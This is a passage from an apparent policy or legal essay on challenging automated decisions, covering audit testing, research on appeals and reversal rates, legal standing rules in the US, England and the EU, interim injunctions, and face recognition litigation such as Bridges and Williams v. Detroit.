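But a changed score isn't always evidence of bias. A 2011 graduate with thirty years of experience is unusual, and a model may score that combination oddly for reasons unrelated to age. Someone who ran enough queries might also be able to copy the model or infer private information about other people, so both papers limit the number of queries. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Operators could also cheat by recognising test queries and treating them differently, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits to catch this. None of these three papers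 reports a trial with real claimants, so it is unclear how many people could use such a tool without help.

Stewart also tries to show that access to evidence matters in practice, using 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. He counted a case as a success if it produced a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 finished cases where they obtained evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. How well the operator had explained its decision made no visible difference.

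As Stewart acknowledges, this very large gap doesn't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a case looks strong. Some of the coding also looks doubtful. Stewart credited claimants with partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which partly reflects the strength of their case. He also classed *Twitter v. Taamneh* as a case with full access to evidence, although it ended before the two sides had exchanged any. The data fit the more modest claim that people who learn nothing about a system rarely win in court.

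### What people think of appeals

Offering an appeal may not make people see a decision as fairer. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the designs improved participants' views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the system's inconsistency, the use of automation and the aims of moderation.

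*AppealMod* (2023), a later study of moderation on Reddit, points out that the experiment's scenarios were hypothetical and that no appeal could change the outcome. The experiment's results may therefore reflect the effect of losing an appeal more than the effect of being able to appeal.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 267 online participants a story about Kim, whose bank refuses a loan for a home or a holiday. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the system was unsure, and whether Kim could appeal. In one type of appeal, Kim could object and add information, but the same system, or the same employee if there was one, reviewed the case. In the other, a new human reviewer looked only at the original information.

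Explanations made participants rate the information Kim received as fairer, and either type of appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. Having an employee check the original decision made no detectable difference. Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of Kim's voice was −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 with a new reviewer.

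The two experiments may be compatible, because Vaccaro's participants wrote appeals that failed, while Yurrita's only read that Kim could appeal. Being able to appeal may make a procedure seem fairer until someone appeals and nothing changes. A bank might therefore get better fairness ratings by adding an appeal that never succeeds. Neither experiment measured whether appeals corrected mistakes.

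It is also unclear how much the choice of reviewer matters. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), earlier research found that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. Yurrita and colleagues found no significant difference between their two types of appeal, but their new reviewer could not consider new information, which might have offset any benefit of having a different person review the decision.

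Studies that ask people what would help tend to find that they want contact with other humans. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, ran design workshops with people from communities that had experienced problems with moderation. Participants wanted better communication and more representation of people like them. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. In these interviews, people wanted help understanding and challenging a decision, and they wanted the right people to take responsibility.

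### Who appeals, and what reversal rates can show

For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) spoke to 29 people near Chennai, India, about applications for land deeds, and to 15 near Boston about housing assistance. The participants included applicants, aid workers, lawyers and officials. None of the decisions involved algorithms, but the obstacles people faced would probably remain if an agency automated the decisions.

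In the Boston area, applicants generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority, and some never received its letters. One immigrant from El Salvador successfully appealed after the authority denied her priority for housing. She never understood the reason for the denial, but her case manager did and guided her through the appeal. She said she would not appeal again, because she did not want to bother anybody.

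Her experience complicates the usual argument for explanations, because she won without understanding the decision herself. She won because somebody else understood it and knew what to do. Lawyers helped other applicants similarly, for example by presenting a tenant's illness as grounds for "reasonable accommodation", a term with legal force in the United States.

The Indian applicants belonged to the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal community. Some officials claimed they had never received an application, so local aid workers kept copies and got officials to sign and date them. Villagers feared retaliation, and residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the list for housing because they had not supported him in an election. Collective action sometimes worked better. Officials had repeatedly refused benefits to women whose husbands had disappeared, because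 the women had no death certificates, but gave way after a group sit-in.

The study is small, and the researchers found many of the applicants through aid groups and lawyers, so it probably overrepresents people who had help. It still gives good reasons to doubt that people who don't appeal are satisfied.

US health insurance has some of the best figures on how often appeals succeed. In 2023, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mainly covers older people, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly overturned 81.7% of those appealed. Some insurers use algorithms in these reviews, but the figures do not separate automated refusals from human ones.

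Of all refusals, 11.7% were appealed, and the insurers reversed 81.7% of those, or about 9.6% of the total. Nobody reviewed the other 88.3%, so the 81.7% reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals. Counting every reversal as an error, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all the unappealed refusals were correct, to 97.9%, if they were all wrong. Even 9.6% may be too high, because an insurer may change its answer after a doctor sends in missing paperwork, and the original refusal could have been reasonable given what the insurer knew.

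People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate lower among those who don't. But if illness, fear or a missed letter stops people from appealing, many bad decisions will go unchallenged. Even a low reversal rate wouldn't be reassuring, because reviewers may defer to the system.

The Reddit study shows that a reversal rate can change while the decisions stay the same. In a four-month randomised experiment, the researchers required some banned users to provide extra information before a moderator would read their appeal. Many gave up. Moderators saw only about 30% of these users' appeals but granted roughly as many as in the comparison group. The success rate among appeals that reached a moderator therefore roughly tripled, although the bans were presumably no worse than before. *AppealMod* presents this mainly as a way to save moderators work, which it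 seems to have done. A benefits agency that tried the same thing might deter the claimants who find forms hardest from appealing. An agency could better estimate its error rate by having independent reviewers check a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed.

### When there is no decision to contest

Nearly all of this research assumes that a system has made a decision about an identified person. Huang and Grote define contestability as information that such a person can use to demand that the decision be revoked. Stewart's right to test a system begins with an adverse decision. This assumption leaves out bystanders such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car or a woman shown in a fake image.

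The broader design framework from Alfrink and colleagues offers these bystanders more, because safeguards and outside scrutiny can protect people the system makes no decision about. Huang and Grote discuss whether a model should be used at all separately, under "justification". They place the burden of proof on developers and operators, who have to show that the model is reliable. That seems right for a driverless car, since pedestrians can't be expected to test its software. But pedestrians must then rely on experts and officials to test it, and have no way to make them do so.

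Testing with altered inputs could still help after some accidents. An investigator could replay the data a car recorded before a collision, change the pedestrian's position or clothing, and see whether the software would have braked. This requires a preserved recording and a working copy of the software, but the software need not have made a decision about the victim. The test could also reveal a fault that endangers other people. It is less useful to the woman in the fake image. She already knows the picture is false, and testing whether the program would still produce such pictures of her would mean trying to make another one.

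## Who is allowed to bring a case?

A person who can prove that a system is faulty may still not be allowed to sue its operator, because judges first check whether the claimant has standing, the legal right to bring the case. The rules on standing differ between countries, between US federal and state courts, and between claims for money and requests to halt a system.

### What US federal courts require

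Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a claimant must show that she has suffered or is likely to suffer an injury, that the defendant caused or is likely to cause it, and that the remedy she wants would probably help. The Court restated these requirements in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

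The injury must be "concrete", meaning real rather than abstract, and must affect the claimant personally. The Court wrote that a claimant "cannot be a mere bystander", meaning someone who simply objects to what others are doing. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi easily passes this test, even if she had no other connection to the taxi.

Causation is harder to show when someone sues the government for regulating somebody else too loosely. The pedestrian who sues the taxi company has to connect her injury to its car, while people who live nearby and sue the agency that licensed the taxis have to show that the licence will predictably lead the company to do something that injures them.

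### Who does a false terrorist alert harm?

In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report listed him as a possible match for someone on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. The credit agency TransUnion had used software that compared only first and last names.

Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of 8,185 people who had received letters from TransUnion about similar alerts. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or more than $60 million in total.

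In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that most members of the class suing TransUnion had no standing. The company had sent the reports of only 1,853 of them to potential creditors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021). They could claim damages for its careless procedures because the Court considered their injury similar to the damage to reputation that courts have long recognised. The other 6,332 could not, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion compared their files to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

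The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time. The Court replied that a risk that never materialised could not, on its own, support a claim for damages. Only Ramirez had standing on two further claims, about defects in TransUnion's letters. Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) predicted that the decision would make it harder to bring class actions over statutory breaches that caused no further harm.

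In *Standing and Privacy Harms*, the legal scholars Solove and Citron (2021) object that a false record can do damage before anyone else sees it. Someone who knows her file lists her as a possible terrorist would be wise not to apply for a loan or a job until the agency corrects it. This argument is convincing for people who knew about the alert, but the class offered no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had even opened TransUnion's letters.

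Justice Clarence Thomas, usually one of the most conservative members of the Court, dissented along with its three liberals. He argued that a person whose private legal right had been violated could traditionally sue without showing further harm. The first US Congress, for example, let copyright holders collect damages even if they had lost no money.

The ruling could also weaken laws that entitle people to information. According to the Congressional Research Service, a right to see one's personal data resembles the right to a complete credit file that the class tried to enforce. If a company ignores a person's request for her data, she may need to show additional harm before a federal court will hear the case, and she may need the data to show it.

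### Asking a court to prevent the next injury

On 6 October 1976, Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons for a traffic violation. According to a federal trial court, they put him in a chokehold without provocation. The hold knocked him unconscious and injured his larynx. Lyons sued for damages and for an injunction barring the police from using chokeholds on people who were not threatening deadly force. By May 1982, police chokeholds had reportedly killed 15 people in the city.

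In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court said that Lyons could presumably claim damages for being choked by police, but had no standing to seek an injunction because he had not shown that they were likely to choke him again. To show this, he would have had to claim that he would have another encounter with the police, and that either every officer always choked everyone they encountered or the city had ordered or authorised them to do so. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that nobody can prove he will be choked in the future, so nobody could challenge the policy, and the city could continue it as long as it paid damages.

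Under *Lyons* and *TransUnion*, a person can seek damages for a past injury but must face a serious risk of future injury to seek an injunction, and that risk alone does not support damages. A man arrested because of a false face recognition match could therefore sue for compensation, but to halt the software he would have to show that it was likely to misidentify him again. A benefits claimant whose payments an agency recalculates every month is better placed to seek an injunction, as is Ashley St. Clair, who says that fake images of her kept appearing.

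*Lyons* still matters. In September 2025, the Supreme Court suspended a judge's order restricting immigration stops in the Los Angeles area. The majority gave no reasons, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the people who had sued probably lacked standing under *Lyons*. *Lyons Remedies and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) argues that he was wrong, partly because the facts and procedure differed from those in *Lyons*. His opinion does not bind other courts, though it may influence them.

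In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing, because a future injury had to be "certainly impending". For the injury to happen, the government would have to target one of their contacts, use this law rather than another power, get approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting the contact's communications, and catch a conversation with one of the claimants.

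Long chains like this quickly become improbable. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 33%. But the Court acknowledged in a footnote in *Clapper* that it has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough to sue. In 2010, for example, it let conventional alfalfa farmers challenge the government's decision to deregulate a genetically engineered variety. They faced a substantial risk that the engineered crop would contaminate theirs, and they would have to pay for testing.

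The claimants in *Clapper* had also spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by travelling to meet people in person. The Court refused to count these costs, because otherwise anyone could get standing "for the price of a plane ticket".

Because the surveillance was secret, they could not show that the government was monitoring them, and the Court said the government did not have to tell them, or even a judge in private, whether it was. Two years later, a federal appeals court let the American Civil Liberties Union challenge a different surveillance programme, after a leaked order revealed that the government was collecting call records from the group's phone company. People who suspect that a secret system is scoring them may likewise be unable to sue until someone leaks a document or a public records request succeeds.

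### Can an advocacy group sue instead?

*Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* makes it difficult for a campaign group to sue in place of individuals who can't show that they will be harmed. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued the US drug regulator for relaxing its rules on mifepristone, an abortion pill. They did not prescribe the drug. The associations argued that the regulator's decisions had forced them to spend time and money on studies, petitions and public education.

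The Supreme Court unanimously held that none of the plaintiffs had standing. It said a group that has suffered no other injury "cannot spend its way into standing" by opposing something. Otherwise, any organisation could challenge almost any federal policy by spending a dollar to oppose it.

The Court distinguished a 1982 case about a housing charity called HOME. A landlord had given false information about vacant apartments to HOME's black employees, which interfered with its work advising people looking for homes. This distinction could mean that a charity whose advisers get false answers from a landlord's chatbot has standing, but one that publishes a report criticising the chatbot does not.

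Groups can also sue on behalf of their members, but at least one member must have standing and the case must fit the group's purpose. The Houston teachers' union did this when it sued alongside individual teachers over the EVAAS scores. This option works well for unions, but people hit by cars or shown in fake images rarely belong to an organisation that represents them. It may also become less secure, because Justice Thomas questioned whether the Constitution allows such suits in a separate opinion in the mifepristone case.

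### What state courts allow

Article III does not apply to state courts. Each state has its own rules about who can sue, so some of the 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion* might have been able to bring their claims in state court.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A claimant can use it to enforce many other laws, including some that don't themselves let individuals sue. Anyone could once sue under it on behalf of the public, even without being injured. Critics said lawyers were exploiting this to file frivolous cases against small businesses. In 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which allows private lawsuits only by people who have "lost money or property" because of the practice.

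The loss can be tiny. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court considered whether employees' time could count. The health insurer Aetna had threatened to remove doctors from its network if they referred too many patients outside it. The policy did not apply to the association, which represents doctors, but its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors, helping those affected and asking regulators to act.

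The court unanimously held that the time the association spent responding to Aetna's policy could count as lost property, because the association could have used it for something else. A group has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had, but money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it doesn't count. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the policy was legal.

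*Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (At the Lectern, 2023) points out that the group also need not have been a customer or competitor of the company. Ryan Mellino, a lawyer at the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, notes that the court rejected Aetna's argument that claimants must have had "business dealings" with the company they sue. This is useful for bystanders. For example, a tenants' group that already helps people find homes could probably sue a company whose screening software wrongly rejects those people, if dealing with the rejections took up its staff's time.

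A year later, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the mifepristone case. That decision does not overturn *Aetna*, because the California court was interpreting a state law. If a company moves such a case to federal court and the group lacks standing there, the federal judge normally has to send it back to state court.

A woman depicted in a fake nude cannot sue under California's law if the image has cost her no money, although her injury would probably be concrete enough for a federal court. Private claimants can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages. They also cannot use this law against public agencies, although California separately lets local taxpayers sue to stop illegal spending by local government.

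### Why not let anyone sue?

The US Supreme Court's main argument for narrow standing is that courts should not set general policy. If doctors could challenge a safety rule because it might send them more patients, an emergency room doctor could sue over a higher speed limit. Legislators can weigh the interests of everyone affected, while a judge mostly hears from the two sides in a case. The Court also wants the people most directly affected to decide whether to sue. Otherwise, a campaign group might try to halt a benefits program that many claimants like because it pays them faster.

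Another worry is that a company could face a flood of claims, and owe an enormous sum, for making the same minor mistake in thousands of files. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, even Citron and Solove recognise the danger of damages far out of proportion to the offence.

The argument for wider standing is that narrow rules leave no one able to challenge some harms. Suppose face recognition cameras in a city of one million people wrongly flag about 1,000 residents each year. Each resident's annual risk is only 0.1%, which is probably too low for an injunction. Other harms are certain but too small to justify a lawsuit. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) gives the example of navigation apps that send drivers through residential streets. Each detour adds little noise or pollution, but together they can make a street less safe.

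The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that a plaintiff doesn't have standing just because nobody else could sue, saying that some questions belong to politics. This is a reasonable answer when opponents of a policy know about it and can organise, as opponents of abortion can, but it is less persuasive when people don't know that a system is affecting them.

The fear of a flood of lawsuits is mainly a reason to limit damages, because if one group sues for an injunction, the company faces one case and doesn't have to pay thousands of victims. The concern about judges making policy applies more strongly to injunctions, since they can change how a system treats everyone. But a court can partly address that concern by denying or narrowing the injunction rather than refusing to hear the case. California's approach seems sensible because it lets some outside groups seek an injunction but not damages.

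### England and the European Union

In England and Wales, anyone seeking judicial review needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Judges apply this test flexibly. In a 1994 case about British aid for a dam in Malaysia, the High Court let a campaign group sue partly because nobody else was likely to, an argument the US Supreme Court rejects. Claimants also need the court's permission to proceed, so judges can filter out weak cases early.

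Campaign groups cannot always bring a case. In 2022, the High Court held that the Good Law Project, a campaign group with very broad aims, could not challenge certain government appointments, but it allowed the Runnymede Trust, a racial equality charity, to argue that the government had neglected its equality duties in making some of them. Only a "victim" of the alleged violation can bring a claim under the Human Rights Act, which usually excludes campaign groups.

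Ed Bridges, who brought the South Wales face recognition case, had no record that the cameras had scanned him. But the police did not dispute that the cameras had probably captured his face, and the case went ahead. In a US federal court, he might have spent years trying to prove that he had been scanned.

Article 79 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people go to court if they believe an organisation has violated their rights by processing their personal data unlawfully. Under Article 80(1), they can authorise a non-profit body to act for them. Article 80(2) lets EU countries allow such bodies to act without this authorisation, though not to claim compensation. In 2022, the CJEU confirmed that a German consumer federation could sue Meta in this way without identifying a specific person whose rights the company had violated.

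The EU's Representative Actions Directive has applied since June 2023. It requires every member country to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers for breaching any of a long list of EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. An organisation that wants an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the business was careless. In compensation cases, each country decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in.

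This solves much of the problem of small, scattered harms, but mainly for consumers harmed by businesses. It offers little to a benefits claimant challenging a public agency or a worker challenging an employer. It is less clear whether a pedestrian or a person in a fake image counts as a consumer, since neither was buying or using anything.

The UK does not apply the directive and has not adopted the option in Article 80(2). In 2021, its Supreme Court blocked Richard Lloyd's claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, whom the company had allegedly tracked without consent. Lloyd wanted the same sum for every user without proving what had happened to each one. The court held that the law required individual proof, which would have cost far more than most of the claims were worth.

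### When the data is about somebody else

GDPR rights belong to the person whose data an organisation uses, but a system can harm people without using data about them. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, commissioned the law firm AWO to examine what such people could do under UK law in three hypothetical cases.

In the first, London's police use anonymous crime statistics to decide where to patrol. The software sends more officers to areas with many ethnic minority residents, who then face more searches. According to Tennison, residents and local community groups would have standing to seek judicial review. They would have to act within three months of the system's introduction or of a specific decision, but the police might never announce that they were using the system. Even if the court limited the costs they might have to pay, they would need at least £20,000 to £30,000.

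Winning might not change much. Public bodies must give "due regard" to equality, but the police could consider the effects on minorities and lawfully decide to continue. The residents would get no compensation either.

In the second case, a train company's software raises fares when demand is high. Consumer law would require the company to show prices clearly, and competition law would forbid systematically excessive prices. Passengers could complain of indirect discrimination if the fares harmed a protected group most, but the company could probably defend the fares as a proportionate way of spreading demand. In the third case, a social media company removes legitimate posts, which harms people who wanted to read LGBTQ+ or non-English content.

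AWO concluded that people have less protection when the data is not about them. Tennison's summary, *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?*, lists obstacles that include limits on who can sue and a lack of information about the systems. The police case suggests that even when standing rules are generous, residents may be unable to discover the system in time or afford a lawyer.

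### A right for groups to contest

Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, propose a group right to contest, which a community could use by showing that a system discriminates against it or otherwise harms it. They note that many laws now encourage organisations to consult affected communities, but that this consultation is often voluntary.

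One suggestion is to let a single representative challenge force the operator to redo its decisions about a whole group. Another is to let the number of individual challenges trigger a response. If enough of the people affected contested a system, the operator would have to reassess its risks and notify the regulator. If even more did, the regulator could order the operator to withdraw the system.

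Redoing decisions for a whole group would help people who never appeal. For instance, the Indian villagers who feared retaliation for complaining could benefit from someone else's challenge.

A threshold based on the number of complaints is riskier because well-organised people could reach it over a minor inconvenience, while a poor community with a serious grievance might not. Kaminski and Malgieri recognise part of this problem when they warn against treating a lack of complaints as proof that a system is acceptable. A regulator could lower the threshold for systems that affect people who rarely complain, or review those systems regardless of the number of complaints.

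It can also be unclear who speaks for the group. Tennison cites the legal scholar Asaf Lubin, who worries that collective data rights could let a majority override a minority. For example, some residents of a neighbourhood may want fewer police searches while others want more officers on patrol. A court or regulator could reduce this danger by hearing from dissenting members before it acts, and by letting individuals keep the right to contest the group's decisions.

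## When will a court order a system to stop?

A claimant with standing to seek an injunction still has to persuade a judge to grant it. Judges have discretion over these orders and often hesitate to stop a system that other people may depend on. Lawsuits can take years, so someone whose payments have stopped will usually want an interim order, which the judge has to consider before hearing most of the evidence.

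### What the claimant has to show

The main US test for interim orders comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), in which environmental groups sought to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because the sound can injure marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest.

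Irreparable harm is harm that money paid later cannot repair. A lower court had required only a possibility of such harm. According to a summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Supreme Court required that the harm be likely, and thought that the Navy's interest in realistic training "plainly outweighed" the harm to the animals in any case.

Lost money does not usually count as irreparable harm, because a court can award compensation later. An eviction caused by the lost money may count, and so may the continued spread of a fake nude.

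A bystander can prove that a system broke the law and still receive only money, because winning a case does not guarantee a permanent injunction. MercExchange proved that the online marketplace eBay had infringed its patent, and an appeals court held that an injunction should nearly always follow. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006). The winner must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that damages would not be enough, that the balance of hardship justifies an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

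English courts decide whether to grant an interim injunction, a temporary order made before trial, using a test from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon*, a 1975 dispute over surgical stitches. The claimant first has to show "a serious question to be tried", which means that the claim is not frivolous or vexatious (*Interim Injunctions in Patents Cases*, a case summary). The judge then considers whether damages would be an adequate remedy for the claimant, then for the defendant, and finally where the "balance of convenience" lies, according to *Interim Injunctions Finding The Balance*, a guide from the barristers at 8 New Square. A judge applied the same test in March 2025 in *AstraZeneca v Glenmark*, a dispute between two drug companies.

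A claimant with a 30% chance of winning could pass the first step of the English test but would struggle under *Winter*. But when the defendant is a public body, English judges also give weight to the public interest in letting it carry out its policies.

An interim order can be expensive for the claimant in both countries. An English claimant normally has to promise to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, and a US claimant normally has to post a bond. Few people claiming benefits could afford either. Judges in both countries can waive the requirement or set a token sum, and someone without savings needs to ask for this at the start.

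### Posner's formula

In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), the US appeals judge Richard Posner tried to reduce the interim decision to a line of algebra. A supplier of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, which won a preliminary injunction keeping the contract alive. Posner reasoned that a judge who acts on incomplete evidence risks two mistakes: refusing an order to a claimant who later wins, and granting one to a claimant who later loses. The judge should choose the course with the lower expected cost, and so grant the order only if

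P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the claimant's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm the claimant would suffer if the judge wrongly refused the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant would suffer if the judge wrongly granted it. The judge can also count harm to third parties on either side.

Suppose an agency stops paying 1,000 households $600 a month each because its software classified them as no longer entitled to the money. The trial is six months away, and the households want their payments restored until then. The judge gives them a 40% chance of winning. For simplicity, assume that either all of them are entitled to the money or none are.

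If the judge wrongly refuses the order, the agency will eventually repay the $3.6 million it withheld, so the irreparable harm is the evictions and missed medicine. The judge values these at $2,000 per household, or $2 million in total. If the judge wrongly grants the order, the agency will pay out $3.6 million it did not owe and recover only a quarter, losing $2.7 million.

| Order requested | P × Hp | (1 − P) × Hd | Result |
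|---|---|---|---|
| Restore all payments | 0.4 × $2.0m = $0.80m | 0.6 × $2.7m = $1.62m | Refuse |
| Restore all payments, with the harm valued at $5,000 per household | 0.4 × $5.0m = $2.00m | 0.6 × $2.7m = $1.62m | Grant |
| Have a human check each case | 0.4 × $1.6m = $0.64m | 0.6 × $0.5m = $0.30m | Grant |

On the judge's original figures, the households would need a better than 57% chance of winning to get all the payments restored, because P has to exceed Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd). But their 40% chance of winning would be enough if the judge thought the evictions and missed medicine were worse. The last row assumes that human checks would prevent 80% of the harm if the households are right, and cost the agency $500,000 if the households are wrong. A court can grant a modest request even when it would refuse a sweeping one, because the modest request costs the defendant much less.

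Courts seldom calculate this way. Nobody can reliably quantify the chance of winning a case that has barely started, and an eviction has no market price. Posner himself wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and that the factors "usually cannot be quantified". The legal scholar Linda Mullenix called his efforts "an abomination in theory and practice" in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987).

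The formula also fits poorly with *Winter*. It would let a claimant with a 20% chance of winning get an order if her potential harm were more than four times the defendant's, but *Winter* requires her to show that she is likely to win. Some US appeals courts still let very serious harm make up for a somewhat weaker case. The formula is probably most useful as a reminder of what to prove, including the harm to people outside the case.

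### When the judges think the system is lawful

In April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim order to stop the training. The request was urgent because it is very hard to remove somebody's data from a model after training.

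The court refused on 23 May. After a provisional examination, it concluded that Meta had a legitimate interest under the GDPR in using the data and could not train its models as effectively by means that intruded less on people's privacy. It took into account that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. It also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data.

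Users can change their own settings, but a person in a friend's holiday photo cannot make the friend's post private. The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. When someone's post contains such information about another person, the court reasoned, the ban on processing it takes effect only once that person asks for its removal. That is a heavy burden for people who may not know the post exists.

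The ruling ended the request for an interim order but did not settle the legal question for other courts. In August 2025, after Meta's training had begun, a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because the court did not consider the matter urgent.

### Stopping, narrowing, restoring or declaring

A judge who agrees with the claimant can issue several kinds of order. The broadest stops the whole system, as happened with SyRI. A narrower one forbids a particular use. For example, it might let police search a face database but forbid them from arresting anyone solely because of a match.

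An order can also restore the previous situation. In the stapler case, the supplier had to tell dealers that American Hospital Supply was still its distributor. For a benefits claimant, the equivalent would be an order to resume her old payments until the case ends.

A court can also let a system keep running but require notice, a hearing or human review before its output affects anyone. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that Social Security recipients who asked the government to waive an overpayment were entitled to an oral hearing before it recovered the money from their benefits. Such orders suit a system that makes scattered mistakes a person could spot. They are less suitable when the operator had no legal power to use the system, or when reviewers tend to approve whatever it recommends.

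Finally, a court can declare that the defendant acted unlawfully without ordering it to stop. English judges often do this in cases against public bodies, which they expect to comply without an injunction. A declaration leaves the operator to decide whether to abandon or repair the system.

### Face recognition returns under new rules

In *Bridges v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales granted Ed Bridges a declaration but did not order the police to stop using live face recognition. The court declared that the police had used it without a proper legal basis for interfering with private life, had carried out an inadequate data protection assessment, and had breached their duty to consider equality.

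Tomlinson (2020) calls *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* the first successful legal challenge to live face recognition. The main defect was that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. But the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate, meaning it intruded too much on privacy for what it achieved, so the police could fix the defects with better rules and checks. South Wales Police resumed live face recognition in 2023, after the body that sets professional standards for the police issued national guidance.

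A second case tested what such rules must contain. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. The Met adopted a new policy that September, and the court considered only the new policy.

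In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition, finding that it limited officers' discretion enough (*Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, 2026). The policy allows the technology in only three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires an assessment of proportionality before every deployment.

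Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned. Meanwhile, the technology is spreading, and in August 2026 eight civil society groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to drop plans to introduce it (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*).

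If a claimant wins because the rules are too vague, the operator can use the ruling to write clearer ones. A win on proportionality would be harder to undo, because clearer rules do not make the scanning itself less intrusive. It is also harder to achieve, because judges are reluctant to decide how useful a police technology is.

### A settlement that a judge can enforce

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters in January 2020, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifting suspect. They held him for thirty hours (Open Casebook, *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*). He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and to change its rules.

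The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) prohibits Detroit police from arresting someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a witness picking the person out of a lineup. They need further independent evidence. The lineup rule is important because software that searches for similar faces is likely to produce someone who also looks right to a witness.

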